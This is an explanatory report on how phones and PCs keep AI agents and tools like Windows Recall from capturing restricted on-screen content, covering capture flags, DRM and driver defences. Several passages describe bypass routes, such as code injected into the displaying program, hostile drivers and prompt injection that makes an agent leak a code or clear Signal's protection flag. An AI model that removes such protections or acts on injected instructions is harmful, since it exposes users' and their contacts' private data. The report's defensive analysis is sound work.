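# Preventing AI Agents from Reading Restricted On-Screen Content

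## How an agent reads a screen and where it can be stopped

AI agents that operate phones and computers observe the state of the device, then tap, type or click, roughly as a person would. Most observe it through screenshots. An agent booking a train ticket therefore also sees whatever else appears on the screen while it works, such as a friend's message or a bank balance. Software can copy these screenshots, store them, or send them to a model on a company's servers.

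Restricted content is displayed material that the user, the app developer, an employer or the law does not allow the agent to read. Developers, operating-system companies and legislators have tried to keep it from agents using settings that blank a window in screenshots, video hardware that ordinary software cannot read, permissions, lists of excluded apps, software that covers private details before a model receives the picture, and data-protection law. How well each method works depends on the type of agent and how it gets its information.

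### The agent loop

Google's *Computer use*, the documentation for the tool that lets its Gemini models operate a screen, describes a four-step loop. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The program performs the action, then takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the loop repeats until the task ends. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* document the same loop. Anthropic's screenshot command captures the full display, and its zoom command returns any chosen region at full resolution, so making text small does not protect it from being read.

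The agent's model usually runs on a remote server. Phones often lack the computing power for this kind of reasoning, so screenshots go to a cloud service, according to *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a study of what phone agents' screenshots reveal. The service may keep the screenshots for up to 30 days by default in its abuse-monitoring logs, and longer in some stored conversations. All ten agent systems compared in the study take screenshots, and four also take the structured description of the interface meant for assistive software.

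*CAPED* (2026), a proposal for a privacy filter on the phone, describes the loop formally. Given an instruction *T*, the device captures the screen *Sₜ*, the agent predicts an action *aₜ*, and the device executes it and captures the next screen. Each *Sₜ* is a disclosure, whatever the agent does next. Google's tool can hold back a risky click until the user confirms it, but by then the model already has the screenshot it based the click on. In Cen and colleagues' test runs, a routine task took 11.4 screenshots on average.

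### The path of a login code

Suppose a bank's phone app displays a six-digit login code that the customer has to type into the bank's website on a laptop. Meanwhile, an agent is working on an unrelated task on the same phone.

The code starts as six characters of text in the app's own memory, where other apps cannot ordinarily read it. To show the code, the app draws it as pixels in a block of memory behind the app's window. The Android Open Source Project's *Graphics* documentation calls this block a surface. The surface passes through a queue to the compositor, the operating-system component that combines all windows into the single image sent to the display. Android's compositor can hand part of this work to dedicated display hardware. The finished image is held in memory called the frame buffer until it is displayed. The operating system manages the frame buffer through a driver, which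 is privileged software that controls the graphics chip. The image then travels over a cable to the panel, which turns it into light that reaches the customer's eye and anything else facing the screen.

The compositor matters most for protection because it still has each window as a separate item. The operating system can leave the bank's window out of a screenshot while continuing to send it to the panel, and both Windows and Android let developers ask for this. Further along there is only one picture, with nothing in it to mark six of the digits as the bank's. Protection at that point has to cover the whole picture, or else recognise the code by its appearance. (Protected video is an exception, since special hardware can keep it apart all the way to the display.)

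### Ways to obtain the code

| Route | What the agent obtains | Where the copy comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture of the display or of one window | The compositor |
| Screen recording or sharing | A stream of such pictures | The compositor |
| Accessibility service | The code as text, and control of the buttons | The app's description of its own interface |
| Web page structure | The code as text, if a web page shows it | The browser |
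| Notification | The code as text, if the bank also sends it as a message | The operating system's notification store |
| Stored file | A saved message or an old screenshot | The device's storage |
| Camera | A photograph of the panel | Light leaving the screen |

Blanking the bank's window in the compositor stops screenshots and recordings. The remaining routes stay open, and each needs its own control.

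Apps supply their interface text to accessibility services so that screen readers for blind people can work. These services can read other apps' text and operate their controls, and malware can request the same permission. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) describes attackers using it to read passwords and financial details and to inject touches. Android 16 lets developers mark part of a screen as sensitive, which hides it from every app that has not declared itself an accessibility tool. A separate setting, FLAG_SECURE, blanks a window in screenshots. A bank app that sets only FLAG_SECURE leaves its text exposed to accessibility services, and one that uses only the sensitive marking leaves its pixels exposed to screenshots.

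On a website, the equivalent is the underlying tree of text and buttons that the browser uses to draw what the customer sees. Anthropic offers a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself.

Many banks send login codes by text message, which then appear in notifications. Before Android 15, any app with permission to read notifications could read these codes. Now only certain trusted apps can, as Android Authority's *Here's how Android 15 protects your two-factor authentication codes from malicious apps* explains. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes an added protection for the text messages themselves. Android hides codes in them from most apps for three hours, by which time a login code has normally expired. Google's *Behavior changes* page lists exemptions, including the "default SMS assistant app" and companion apps for connected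 devices, but it is unclear from this wording whether a general AI assistant qualifies.

Copies of on-screen content can also remain after it leaves the display. In April 2026, 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* described how investigators recovered incoming messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, after the app had been deleted, because the iPhone had kept the text of the notifications. Apple has since changed this and purged the old copies, according to 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*. The case shows that hiding a window doesn't remove a copy the operating system has already saved elsewhere. It is not evidence that agents read this store, because the FBI had the phone and forensic tools, far more access than an ordinary app or agent has.

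Signal began blocking screenshots in November 2026 to guard against built-in assistants. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, its president, Whittaker (2026), concedes that this protection is incomplete because an agent might still fetch content from the device's files. She asks operating-system companies for a single opt-out that covers screen reading, files, notifications and programming interfaces. Such an opt-out would not stop an agent from reading the screen through a camera pointed at it.

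### Capture and interpretation

If a protection prevents capture, no software copy of the code is made. The agent gets a blank area where the bank's window was. The bank has to trust only the operating system, not the agent, its developer or the cloud service. However, the agent cannot help inside that window at all, and the customer usually cannot take screenshots of it either.

Other protections allow the code to appear in the screenshot but try to keep the model from reading it. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test suite for privacy in screen-operating agents, describes how masking works: the device captures the screen, one module finds the private parts, another covers them, and the remote model works from the masked screenshot. Masking can hide six digits and leave the rest of the screen usable. But the software has to find the code on every screen where it appears, and the unmasked screenshot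 exists on the device until the code is covered. Telling the model to ignore login codes is a weaker measure of the same kind, as is a provider's promise to delete what it receives.

If a safeguard misses a private detail on the screen, the agent is quite likely to read it. Cen and colleagues invented 50 people, planted 2,960 of their private details in screenshots from routine tasks in 16 Android apps, and gave the screenshots to five models. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, identified about 75% of the details. When it combined evidence across a whole task, it got about 71% of the attributes in the invented profiles right. The weakest model identified 43% of the details. The researchers removed failed clicks and stray pop-ups, which could expose more in real use. Newer models presumably read better. The models identified details stated outright, as a login code on a bank's screen is,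 more easily than ones they had to infer.

### Who is reading

An agent that obeys the rules only needs a way to find out what they are. A label on the window or an instruction from the user is enough, provided the developer has built the agent to check for it. Such an agent mostly captures restricted content by accident, as when it takes a screenshot to find a button and a login code is also on the screen. *CAPED* calls this incidental exposure.

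An assistant built into the operating system may also read far too much, even if it isn't malicious. Whittaker made this complaint about agents and Signal a year before the app's new block, in Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025): "It would need access to your Signal contacts and your Signal messages". The same company writes both the assistant and the compositor that is supposed to keep the assistant out, so an app's request for privacy binds the assistant only as far as that company applies it to its own product. Google says it has grounded Gemini Intelligence, its new set of agent features for Android, in user control, data protection and transparency. Whittaker answers that the companies publish too little about how their agents reach app data for an outside developer to rely on such assurances, and that Signal's engineers have spent months on forensic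 work to find out how the agents do it.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions on a web page or inside an image, and the model mistakes them for the user's. This can make an otherwise well-behaved agent leak information. Anthropic warns that its Claude models sometimes follow such instructions even when they conflict with the user's, despite training against it and automatic scanning of screenshots. Google offers a similar scan, which developers have to switch on. *MaskClaw* (2026), another proposal for a filter on the device, notes that prompt injection can turn a single exposed observation into a later leak, so a code captured early in a task might end up in a form that the agent fills in several steps later. A rule in the agent's instructions is poor protection, since the attack works by overriding instructions. Keeping the code out of the screenshot is much better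 because the agent cannot pass on what it never received.

Malicious software ignores labels and uses any route left open. MITRE ATT&CK's *Access Notifications* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers programs that collect one-time codes from notifications. Only restrictions enforced by the operating system or the hardware can stop such programs. Google has tightened enforcement in Android 17, where Advanced Protection, a strict optional mode, removes accessibility access from every app not labelled an accessibility tool. This will also block some legitimate agents because, as Whittaker observes, third-party agents often work through accessibility settings too, and the permission is the same for a malicious program as for an agent the user installed on purpose.

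### Why encryption ends at the screen

End-to-end encryption protects a message in transit. The sender's device scrambles it, the messaging company carries text it cannot read, and the recipient's device unscrambles it with a key that never leaves that device. To show the message to the recipient, the device has to display it as plain text. From there the message follows the same path as the login code, so an agent that captures the screen can read it without breaking the encryption.

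*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2024) compares an encrypted message to a letter written in code. However well the sender encodes it, the friend who decodes it can still show it to others. The paper adds that the friend has to decide to show the letter, whereas a company can set up a device to send out readable copies without the user doing anything. Encryption keeps messages private only if the software is correct, the device is secure and the people at both ends take care. Operating systems can restrict some of the ways around encryption, and Google's list of changes in Android 17 includes one that stops most apps from accessing end-to-end encrypted messages. Protecting a conversation that is open on the screen still depends on the controls that govern screen capture.

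Those controls also have to serve people who want different things. A user may want the agent to summarise a long group chat, or may want to keep a screenshot. The app's developer may block both, as a bank might to reduce fraud, or as Signal might because it has promised confidentiality to everyone in the chat. Signal lets its users switch the block off, but Whittaker warns that doing so exposes their contacts' messages as well as their own.

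People who message an agent's user have no say in whether the agent reads their messages. Signal's *Screen Security* help page states that the protection works only on the user's own device and cannot stop the other person from taking a screenshot. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read and send messages in Apple's Messages app. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* pointed out that people do not always know whether the other person has let a chatbot into the conversation. It also called this an old problem of human trust, since contacts could always take screenshots and store them anywhere. That is true, but unlike someone taking a single screenshot, an agent with standing access can keep reading for months. TechSpot's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default* (2026) reports that regulators are now focusing on data about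 people who have never used the agent. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted apps stay off until users opt in, and they list the consent of the whole group among the issues designers must resolve.

A login code is easier to protect than a shared conversation, because the bank and the customer both want the code kept secret and can disagree only about how to do that. In a shared conversation, one participant's permission is enough to let an agent read what everyone else wrote.

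## Windows Recall and the flag that hides a window

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that saves a screenshot every few seconds so that the user can search the images later. Recall captures the screen much as most AI agents do, though it is not an agent because it doesn't click or type. The dispute over it showed how little an app developer could do to stop an AI feature built into Windows from capturing a window.

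According to Microsoft's guide to Recall for administrators, Windows takes a new snapshot when the screen has changed since the last one. Software on the computer then analyses and indexes the snapshot's text and images, so a user who remembers a red sofa but not the shop can search for "sofa" and find a picture of the page. Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models locally, and Microsoft does not receive the snapshots. Unless the user or an employer sets a time limit, Windows deletes old snapshots only when the space reserved for them is full, so a message shown for a few seconds may stay searchable for months.

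### What critics found in 2024

The first version did not encrypt this archive of snapshots, and any program on the computer could read it without special permission. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher in Zürich, released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the archive's contents, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, tried ordinary data-stealing malware on it, and the malware got data out before Microsoft's antivirus software caught it, according to The BL:UF's September 2026 overview, *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*.

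An archive like this is more valuable to a thief than the screen itself, because malware that captures the screen gets only what is displayed while it runs. A copy of the Recall database would have included things the user looked at weeks before the malware arrived. AleksandarK reported in *Microsoft Delays Controversial "Recall" Feature for Windows 11 24H2* that Microsoft had pulled Recall from the Windows update due on 18 June 2024 and moved it to its public testing programme.

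### The redesign

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) set out a new design that September. Recall now stays off unless the user turns it on, and users can remove it completely. Windows encrypts each snapshot with a separate key, and only code inside a VBS enclave can use the keys. The enclave is a region of memory that software running beneath Windows isolates from everything else on the machine, including administrators and the core of Windows. Microsoft classes it as a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose memory the main operating system cannot read.

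To search the archive, the user signs in with Windows Hello, which checks a face or fingerprint and accepts a PIN as a fallback. Code in the enclave decrypts the necessary data, runs the search and passes the results to an ordinary Windows program that displays them. Access expires after a while, and the user has to sign in again.

The encryption seems to work. A journalist at Tom's Hardware could not open the database or the snapshot files in late 2024, and Hagenah, who returned to Recall in 2026, called the enclave "rock solid". He instead attacked the program that displays the results, which runs outside the enclave. Windows does not stop other software run by the same user from inserting code into that program. Hagenah's new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, waits until the user has signed in and then collects the decrypted screenshots and text, without needing administrator rights. Beaumont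 confirmed the technique and, according to The BL:UF, saw no alerts from security software.

Microsoft reviewed Hagenah's report for a month and closed it in April 2026, saying the behaviour fits Recall's documented design. The 2024 post partly supports this, because it lists Recall's user interface among the parts that the design does not trust. But the same post claims that the expiring permission restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is what Hagenah's tool does. The redesign protects the archive from someone who steals the laptop or has another account on it, but it gives much less protection from malware running under the user's own account. Hagenah also reported that he could extract screenshots and some metadata without a Windows Hello sign-in, so an attacker may not always need to wait for the user to sign in.

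The PIN is also a weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* found that someone who knew the PIN could open the archive without a face or fingerprint scan, even from another computer through remote-access software.

### Filters and administrator policies

Encryption protects snapshots that Windows has already taken. Recall also has several filters that are supposed to keep some content from being saved at all.

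Users can exclude any installed app from Recall and, in supported browsers, any website. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* lists the gaps in the website filter. The filter covers only the foreground tab, so a filtered site's name can still appear in the row of open tabs or the browser's history. The site's content can also appear inside another page, as when a news article includes a social media post. Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome support filtering by site. Other browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, support only the automatic exclusion of private browsing windows.

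A separate filter, on by default, looks for sensitive information. It runs on the user's computer and uses the classification technology behind Purview, Microsoft's data-protection product for companies. If the filter detects something like a password, national ID number or credit card number, Recall does not save the snapshot.

Windows removes Recall from managed work computers unless an administrator allows it. The administrator can then set storage limits and exclude apps and websites, but cannot turn on snapshot saving for employees or view their snapshots. If the administrator later disallows Recall, Windows deletes the snapshots.

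Since April 2026, companies have also been able to apply their Purview rules to Recall, a change Microsoft announced to administrators in *MC1269217* (2026). This feature removes only the window that contains restricted material and keeps the rest of the snapshot. Microsoft describes using it internally to keep a spreadsheet of salaries out of snapshots while still capturing the employee's other windows. It is off by default and depends on labels that the company has already attached to its documents, or on rules that recognise types of sensitive data. App developers can also pass a sensitivity label to Recall, but the label feeds into the same company-run system, so it is of little use to a messaging app on someone's personal laptop.

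Employers also have the least control over personal laptops. Employees who use their own Copilot+ PCs for work decide whether to turn Recall on, and according to the administrators' guide, Microsoft's device-management tools have no built-in rule for refusing access to computers that run Recall.

All these filters govern what Recall saves. An AI agent from another company that takes its own screenshots has no reason to consult them.

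### Tests of the sensitive-information filter

Avram Piltch tested the filter for Tom's Hardware in late 2024, using mostly invented details. It worked on the payment pages of two online shops, Pimoroni and Adafruit, where Recall saved either a blank form or only the screens before and after it. It failed in three other places. Recall saved a credit card number typed into Notepad next to the words "Capital One Visa", a Social Security number in a PDF loan application, and a card number in a web form that Piltch had built, even though the form explicitly asked for a credit card number. A real card number gave the same results as an invented one.

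Piltch repeated the exercise for The Register in August 2025, after Recall's general release. The filter usually worked when a word like "password" or "pay" was on the screen and often failed otherwise, according to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*. Recall skipped files whose contents were labelled as usernames and passwords, but saved a list of logins without such labels. It blocked a bank's routing and account numbers and Chrome's password manager, but saved the bank's home page and the account balance, according to the technology news site It's FOSS.

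One journalist ran both tests on a small number of cases, so they cannot give an error rate, but they show that the filter can miss ordinary documents. It missed the 2024 web form even though the form contained all the right keywords, so the better results with keywords in 2025 may reflect some improvement. After the first test, Microsoft told Piltch that it would keep working on the filter and asked users to report what it missed.

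The filter may have worked as intended when it let Recall save the bank balance, because Microsoft built it to catch passwords, ID numbers and card numbers. A private conversation or a letter from a doctor can also contain none of these and still be far more sensitive than a card number. Improving this kind of filter would therefore not have solved the problem for Signal.

### Recall in late 2026

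Owners of Copilot+ PCs have been able to turn on Recall since April 2025 (GeekWire, 2026), though Microsoft's help page still labels it a preview. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers can run it, according to GeekWire figures that The BL:UF cites. The University of Pennsylvania's information security office told the university's administrators to disable it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation advises journalists to leave it off unless they have a specific need, because a record of their past activity could expose sources.

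Microsoft may be looking for an alternative to Recall. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) reported in October that the company was testing Pantheon, an app that saves only what the user selects instead of recording the screen automatically. This would largely prevent accidental capture. But WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes Pantheon as a cloud program, whereas Recall keeps everything on the user's computer. Pantheon has no launch date.

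In August 2026, OpenAI released a feature similar to Recall for Macs, called Computer History, which records the user's activity for ChatGPT. According to WinFuture's *ChatGPT macht auf Windows Recall* (2026), it stores its data on the Mac without encryption, which was the main complaint about Recall two years earlier.

### How the window-exclusion flag works

Recall's filters are for users and employers. A developer who wants to keep an app out of Recall on every customer's computer has to use SetWindowDisplayAffinity, a Windows function that dates from Windows 7. It sets the window-exclusion flag, which keeps a window out of ordinary captures. The flag has three possible values.

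| Value | On the monitor | In a screenshot or recording |
|---|---|---|
| WDA_NONE | Visible | Visible |
| WDA_MONITOR | Visible | A black rectangle |
| WDA_EXCLUDEFROMCAPTURE | Visible | Absent, with whatever is behind the window showing instead |

The app passes the function the window to hide and the value to set. Windows then checks that the window is top-level, rather than a button or panel inside another window, and that it belongs to the program making the call. If either check fails, the function returns an error and changes nothing. The second check prevents a program from hiding another program's windows or removing their protection.

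The flag has no effect until something tries to capture the screen. When a capture tool requests a copy of the desktop, the Windows compositor (Desktop Window Manager) prepares one and, depending on the flag's value, blacks out or omits the flagged window in that copy. The security company IOActive points out that the flag does not alter the window's content or stop the capture tool from running.

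Anyone who sees the black rectangle in a capture can tell that an app was hiding a window, how large the window was, and where it was. In a recording, they can also see when it opened and closed. WDA_EXCLUDEFROMCAPTURE, which Microsoft added in Windows 10 version 2004, avoids this by making the capture look as if the app were not running. On older versions of Windows, the function accepts the newer value but still produces the black rectangle, without notifying the app.

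An absent window could confuse an AI agent more than a black one, which at least shows that something is in the way. The agent would see the desktop behind the hidden window and might try to click an icon there, but the click would land on the hidden window.

Developers also have to flag each window separately, and every new window starts unprotected. Dialog boxes, menus, tooltips and pop-up notifications are often separate windows. If a developer flags an app's main window but not a dialog that displays a recovery code, a screenshot will still include the code.

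### Signal's decision

On 21 May 2025, a year after Microsoft announced Recall, Signal began setting the flag by default in its Windows 11 app. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on Signal's blog, explained that Recall still put the contents of private messaging apps at risk despite its redesign, and that Microsoft had given developers no proper setting for keeping an app out of it. Recall already left out private browsing windows by default, and jlund argued that private messages deserve at least the same care. Signal's users could have excluded the app themselves, but they and everyone they wrote to would have had to know about the filter and turn it on.

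The flag applies to all capture tools, not only Recall, so it also blocks screenshots that the user wants to take. Signal acknowledged that people have many legitimate reasons to take screenshots, and warned that some accessibility software, such as screen readers and magnifiers, might stop working correctly. Users can turn the protection off in Signal's settings after confirming a warning. The setting affects only that computer, so it does not interfere with a contact's screen reader on a Mac.

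Someone who depends on a magnifier therefore has to choose between reading their messages comfortably and keeping them out of Recall. Signal blamed Microsoft for this, and called on operating-system companies to give developers a way of refusing AI systems access to sensitive information in their apps. A setting that applied only to AI features would have spared the magnifier. (Signal's broader block in November 2026 grew out of the same complaint.)

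According to IOActive, secure messaging apps, password managers and the locked-down browsers that students use for online exams also use the flag. Microsoft recommends the flag to makers of remote desktop software, and Recall leaves out sessions in several of Microsoft's own remote desktop programs by default.

### The flag as a security control

Microsoft describes the flag in two incompatible ways. *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)*, Microsoft's reference page for developers, contrasts it with security features and with digital rights management (DRM), technology that stops people from copying films, and warns that "there is no guarantee" that the function will strictly protect a window's content. Yet in its guide to Recall for administrators, Microsoft calls it a "DRM flag" and promises that a flagged window will not appear in Recall "or any other screenshot application".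 Signal quoted that promise in its announcement.

Both Signal and the Freedom of the Press Foundation compared the blank Signal window to the black picture people get when they try to capture a streamed film. The results look the same, but the flag is weaker than the strongest film protection, which keeps the decrypted picture in hardware that ordinary software cannot read. A flagged window passes through ordinary memory on its way to the monitor.

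IOActive sorts the ways around the flag into three levels, according to the access they need.

At the lowest level, the user needs no special access and avoids the capture method that the flag covers, for example by photographing the screen.

The next level is code running under the user's own account. Taha Draidia, a consultant at IOActive, studied how well the ownership check protects Signal. When he tried to clear Signal's flag from another program, Windows refused, even when that program had administrator rights, because the check depends on which program is calling, not on its privileges. But code running inside Signal passes the check, since Windows treats its requests as Signal's own. Such code can turn the protection off without an error message or any visible change. Software running under the user's account can often get code into the user's other programs, which is the weakness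 Hagenah exploited in Recall. IOActive concludes that the flag protects Signal only as well as the user's account is protected from hostile code.

The highest level covers drivers and other code in the Windows kernel, which can get the picture without the compositor applying the flag.

Developers can limit the damage somewhat. Any program can read a window's flag, so an app can regularly check its own and blank the window if the value has changed. IOActive also suggests showing secrets only when the user taps on them, and hiding them again quickly. Code that already controls the app could presumably interfere with these checks, though it would have to defeat more protections.

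How much this matters depends on whom the developer is worried about. A password manager mostly needs to keep passwords out of background captures, and its user wants the same thing. In an online exam, the student may be trying to copy the questions, and the student owns the computer, decides what runs on it and has a phone with a camera.

### Remote sessions and virtual machines

IOActive also puts remote sessions at its lowest level. It claims that Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for using one computer from another, turns the compositor off, so a window hidden from local screenshots can appear in full on the other machine. It also says the flag may not work as advertised in simple virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that lack graphics acceleration. It gives no test results for either claim.

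Microsoft's documentation supports only part of this. The reference page says that the flag works only while the compositor is assembling the desktop. It does not say that Remote Desktop turns the compositor off, and it does not mention virtual machines.

Azure Virtual Desktop and Windows 365 let employees use a Windows desktop that runs on a virtual machine in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft's *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop & Windows 365* describes how an administrator can block capture on the employee's own device, or both there and inside the virtual machine. The second option matters for AI agents because an agent running on the virtual machine could otherwise take screenshots without touching the employee's device.

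If the employee connects with software that cannot enforce the block, such as a web browser, the service refuses the connection. Phones and tablets can connect only if a separate company policy blocks screen capture on them. The service is designed to cut off access when the block can't be enforced, whereas IOActive warns that the flag generally fails silently and leaves content exposed. Some Mac apps may not fully respect the block. Microsoft says the feature is not DRM, and suggests adding a watermark that lets administrators trace a photograph of the screen to a particular session.

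None of this shows that an ordinary app's flag still works in a remote session. Azure's protection is a separate feature that an administrator switches on for the whole session. If someone runs Signal on an office computer and views it from home, Signal's flag applies to a window on the office computer. The home computer displays the picture in the remote desktop program's window, which has its own flag. Unless that program sets its flag, a screenshot taken at home could well include the messages, even if the office computer's compositor works correctly. IOActive's practical warning may therefore be right, although the documentation does not support its explanation. Microsoft advises companies to test whether their remote desktop software honours capture protection.

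### The case for using it anyway

IOActive still considers Signal's use of the flag reasonable. Recall takes its snapshots through the general Windows screenshot functions, which the flag covers. It does not insert code into other apps or load drivers to get around the flag. The user is not trying to defeat the protection either, and may not know it exists. Against this threat, a flag that takes one line of code per window and is on by default does more good than a stronger measure that few developers would adopt.

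The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that works only from ordinary screenshots. But on its reference page, Microsoft promises protection only from "a specific set of public operating system features", and Microsoft decides how its own AI features capture the screen. Signal is relying on Recall to keep capturing the screen in the usual way.

Agents that can run programs as well as take screenshots are harder to restrict. They have the access that IOActive describes at its second level, because their programs run under the user's account. A well-behaved agent would leave Signal's flag alone, but if an attacker's instructions take over the agent, it could remove the flag that protects the messages.

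## Hardware-protected video, compromised drivers and re-recording

A streamed film can have much stronger protection than a Signal window. On the best-equipped devices, a trusted execution environment like the one that guards Recall's archive decrypts the film. The frames then travel to the display through memory that apps and the operating system cannot read. Film companies wanted this protection to prevent piracy, but it also keeps the film out of AI agents' screenshots.

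Microsoft's PlayReady and Google's Widevine are two of the main DRM systems that provide this protection. Netflix, Disney+ and Amazon Prime Video use both.

### The licence check

The streaming service sends the film encrypted, so the player needs a licence containing the key. According to Google's overview of Widevine, the player first sends its request to a server run by the streaming service, which checks the request, adds the service's rules and forwards it to the licence service. The resulting licence is tied to the device that requested it.

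PlayReady relies on a certificate that the manufacturer builds into the device and that records the device's security level. Microsoft's *Security Level* describes two checks on this level. The licence server reads the certificate and can offer a weaker device a lower resolution or a smaller catalogue. The licence also specifies a minimum level, and a device below it will not play the film. The device's own software performs this second check, so the check is only as reliable as that software.

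| System and tier | Where decryption happens | Who can get at the decrypted picture |
|---|---|---|
| PlayReady SL150 | Anywhere | Anyone, because this tier is only for testing |
| PlayReady SL2000 | Usually ordinary software | Depends on how well the software hides it |
| PlayReady SL3000 | Trusted execution environment | No software outside that environment |
| Widevine L3 | Ordinary software | Depends on how well the software hides it |
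| Widevine L2 | Trusted execution environment | Software that handles the video after decryption |
| Widevine L1 | Trusted execution environment | No software outside that environment |

Fora Soft, a company that builds video software, says almost no device on sale uses L2. Android's own scale has five levels, ranging from software decryption to handling all video, compressed and uncompressed, in the trusted execution environment (AOSP Books, a guide to Android's source code). A device can therefore have some form of "hardware DRM" and still let the decoded picture into ordinary memory.

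Computers often get weaker protection than phones. According to Bitmovin's *Widevine Security Levels in Depth*, desktop browsers are often limited to L3 even when the machine supports a stronger level. Axinom's *DRM Protection and Screen Recording* says the system cannot reliably control where the picture goes at L3. As a result, an agent's screenshot of a film in a desktop browser may well show the film. This is changing on Windows 11, where Chrome can now play SL3000 video, which previously required Microsoft Edge, according to DoveRunner's *Supporting PlayReady SL3000 on Windows Chrome*.

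### From decryption to a black screenshot

On a device in the top tier, the key goes to the trusted execution environment, which decrypts the film. Microsoft's requirements for SL3000 forbid placing decrypted video anywhere that code outside the environment can read it, and the protection has to withstand any software running there. The requirement for resisting professional hardware tools is looser. A typical consumer should not be able to intercept the video without risking "serious damage to the product or personal injury".

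The decoded frames then go into protected graphics memory. The Android Open Source Project's *BufferQueue and Gralloc* states that neither Android's compositor nor its ordinary graphics driver can access this memory. Dedicated display hardware places the film over the rest of the picture as a separate layer. If the phone switches to combining its layers in the usual way, the film disappears from the display. (Some graphics chips can process protected frames without releasing them, which makes it possible to watch a protected film in a virtual-reality headset, but the manufacturer's driver has to support this.)

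When an agent takes a screenshot during the film, the compositor copies the layers it can read, such as the pause button and the title, which the app draws in the ordinary way. The film appears black because the compositor has its position and size but not its pixels, so no screenshot permission would let the agent capture it. With the window-exclusion flag, by contrast, the compositor has the pixels and leaves them out of the copy.

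The soundtrack gets less protection than the picture. Under Microsoft's *Hardware DRM*, a guide for app developers, services should encrypt the audio with a separate key at the lower SL2000 level, but they may also leave it unencrypted. An agent that cannot see the film might still be able to transcribe the dialogue.

### Encryption on the cable

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the picture on the cable to the display and lets the player check that the device at the other end is licensed, as Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains. Without it, someone could plug a recorder into the video socket and get a perfect copy.

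On Windows, the trusted execution environment enforces this rule for hardware-protected films and applies it to every connected monitor. If a viewer has two monitors and only one supports HDCP, a film that requires HDCP will not play on either. Software DRM would have allowed it to play on the monitor that supports HDCP. The stricter rule leaves less room for mistakes about where the picture is going, but it stops a viewer whose old second monitor lacks HDCP from watching a film they have paid for.

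### What a compromised driver changes

An ordinary desktop lacks this hardware protection, so a compromised display driver can read everything in the frame buffer, including windows hidden from screenshots. IOActive also describes DWMShield, an experimental driver that accesses the window-hiding part of Windows from a lower level, bypassing the check that a program owns the window it wants to change. Programs can send requests to the driver without administrator rights. On a computer with such a driver, an app's developer can't control the flags that hide the app's windows.

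A compromised driver should not be able to read hardware-protected video, because it never receives the decrypted frames. On some Windows computers, the graphics driver carries requests between the player and the trusted execution environment. If that driver were compromised, it could presumably stop the video from playing, but the SL3000 rules should still keep it from reading the frames.

For everything outside the protected path, the defence is to keep hostile drivers from running in the first place.

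Windows normally loads only drivers with a digital signature it trusts, which blocks drivers that an attacker has written from scratch. However, a signature identifies who approved a driver and does not prove that its code is free of mistakes. Attackers have often installed a genuine, signed driver with a known flaw and used the flaw to gain the driver's privileges. Microsoft therefore maintains a blocklist of vulnerable drivers. The list can only cover drivers that somebody has already reported, and blocking one that customers still need may break their hardware.

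Secure boot protects an earlier stage, when the device starts up. Each piece of startup software checks the signature of the next before running it, so an attacker cannot replace the operating system with an altered one without being detected. It does much less against an attack on a system that has already started properly. The Android Open Source Project's *DRM* page lists secure boot, protected frames and a trusted output among the things a device should have for content protection, and notes that some hardware lacks one or more of them.

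With remote attestation, the device sends a server a signed report of what it is running. A bank could then refuse to send a login code to a phone with an altered operating system. The device signs the report with a key kept in protected hardware, so a compromised driver should not be able to forge a clean one. But the report usually covers how the device started and which software version it runs. If an attacker later takes over the system through an unknown flaw, the report may look the same. Attestation also doesn't distinguish a criminal's altered phone from one whose owner chose to install a different version of Android, so a strict bank would lock out both.

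An agent confined to screenshots and clicks cannot directly load a driver, but one that can run programs with administrator rights may be able to. In that case, these defences matter as much against the agent as they do against malware.

### Failures in the software tiers

Most documented breaks of Widevine and PlayReady affect tiers that decrypt in ordinary software. In January 2019, the researcher David Buchanan announced a weakness in Widevine L3. In October 2020, KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported another, which someone had turned into a Chrome extension and posted for download. Google said that this weakness did not affect L1 or L2 and that it was updating the code that hides L3's secrets.

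*Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022) showed why such updates may not be enough. The researchers recovered L3's root secret from a Nexus 5, an old Google phone that many streaming apps still supported, and could then decrypt the versions of films meant for L3 devices. All L3 devices receive the same key for a given film, so updating newer phones does not protect a film that an older, vulnerable phone can still play.

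PlayReady's software tier had a similar problem on a larger scale. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* describes how the research lab extracted film keys on Windows 10 and 11 in 2024. The lab decrypted high-definition films from Canal+ Online and confirmed with a cryptographic check that its keys for Netflix, HBO Max, Amazon Prime Video and Sky Showtime were genuine. Amazon told journalists it had no evidence that anyone was misusing the technique against Prime Video.

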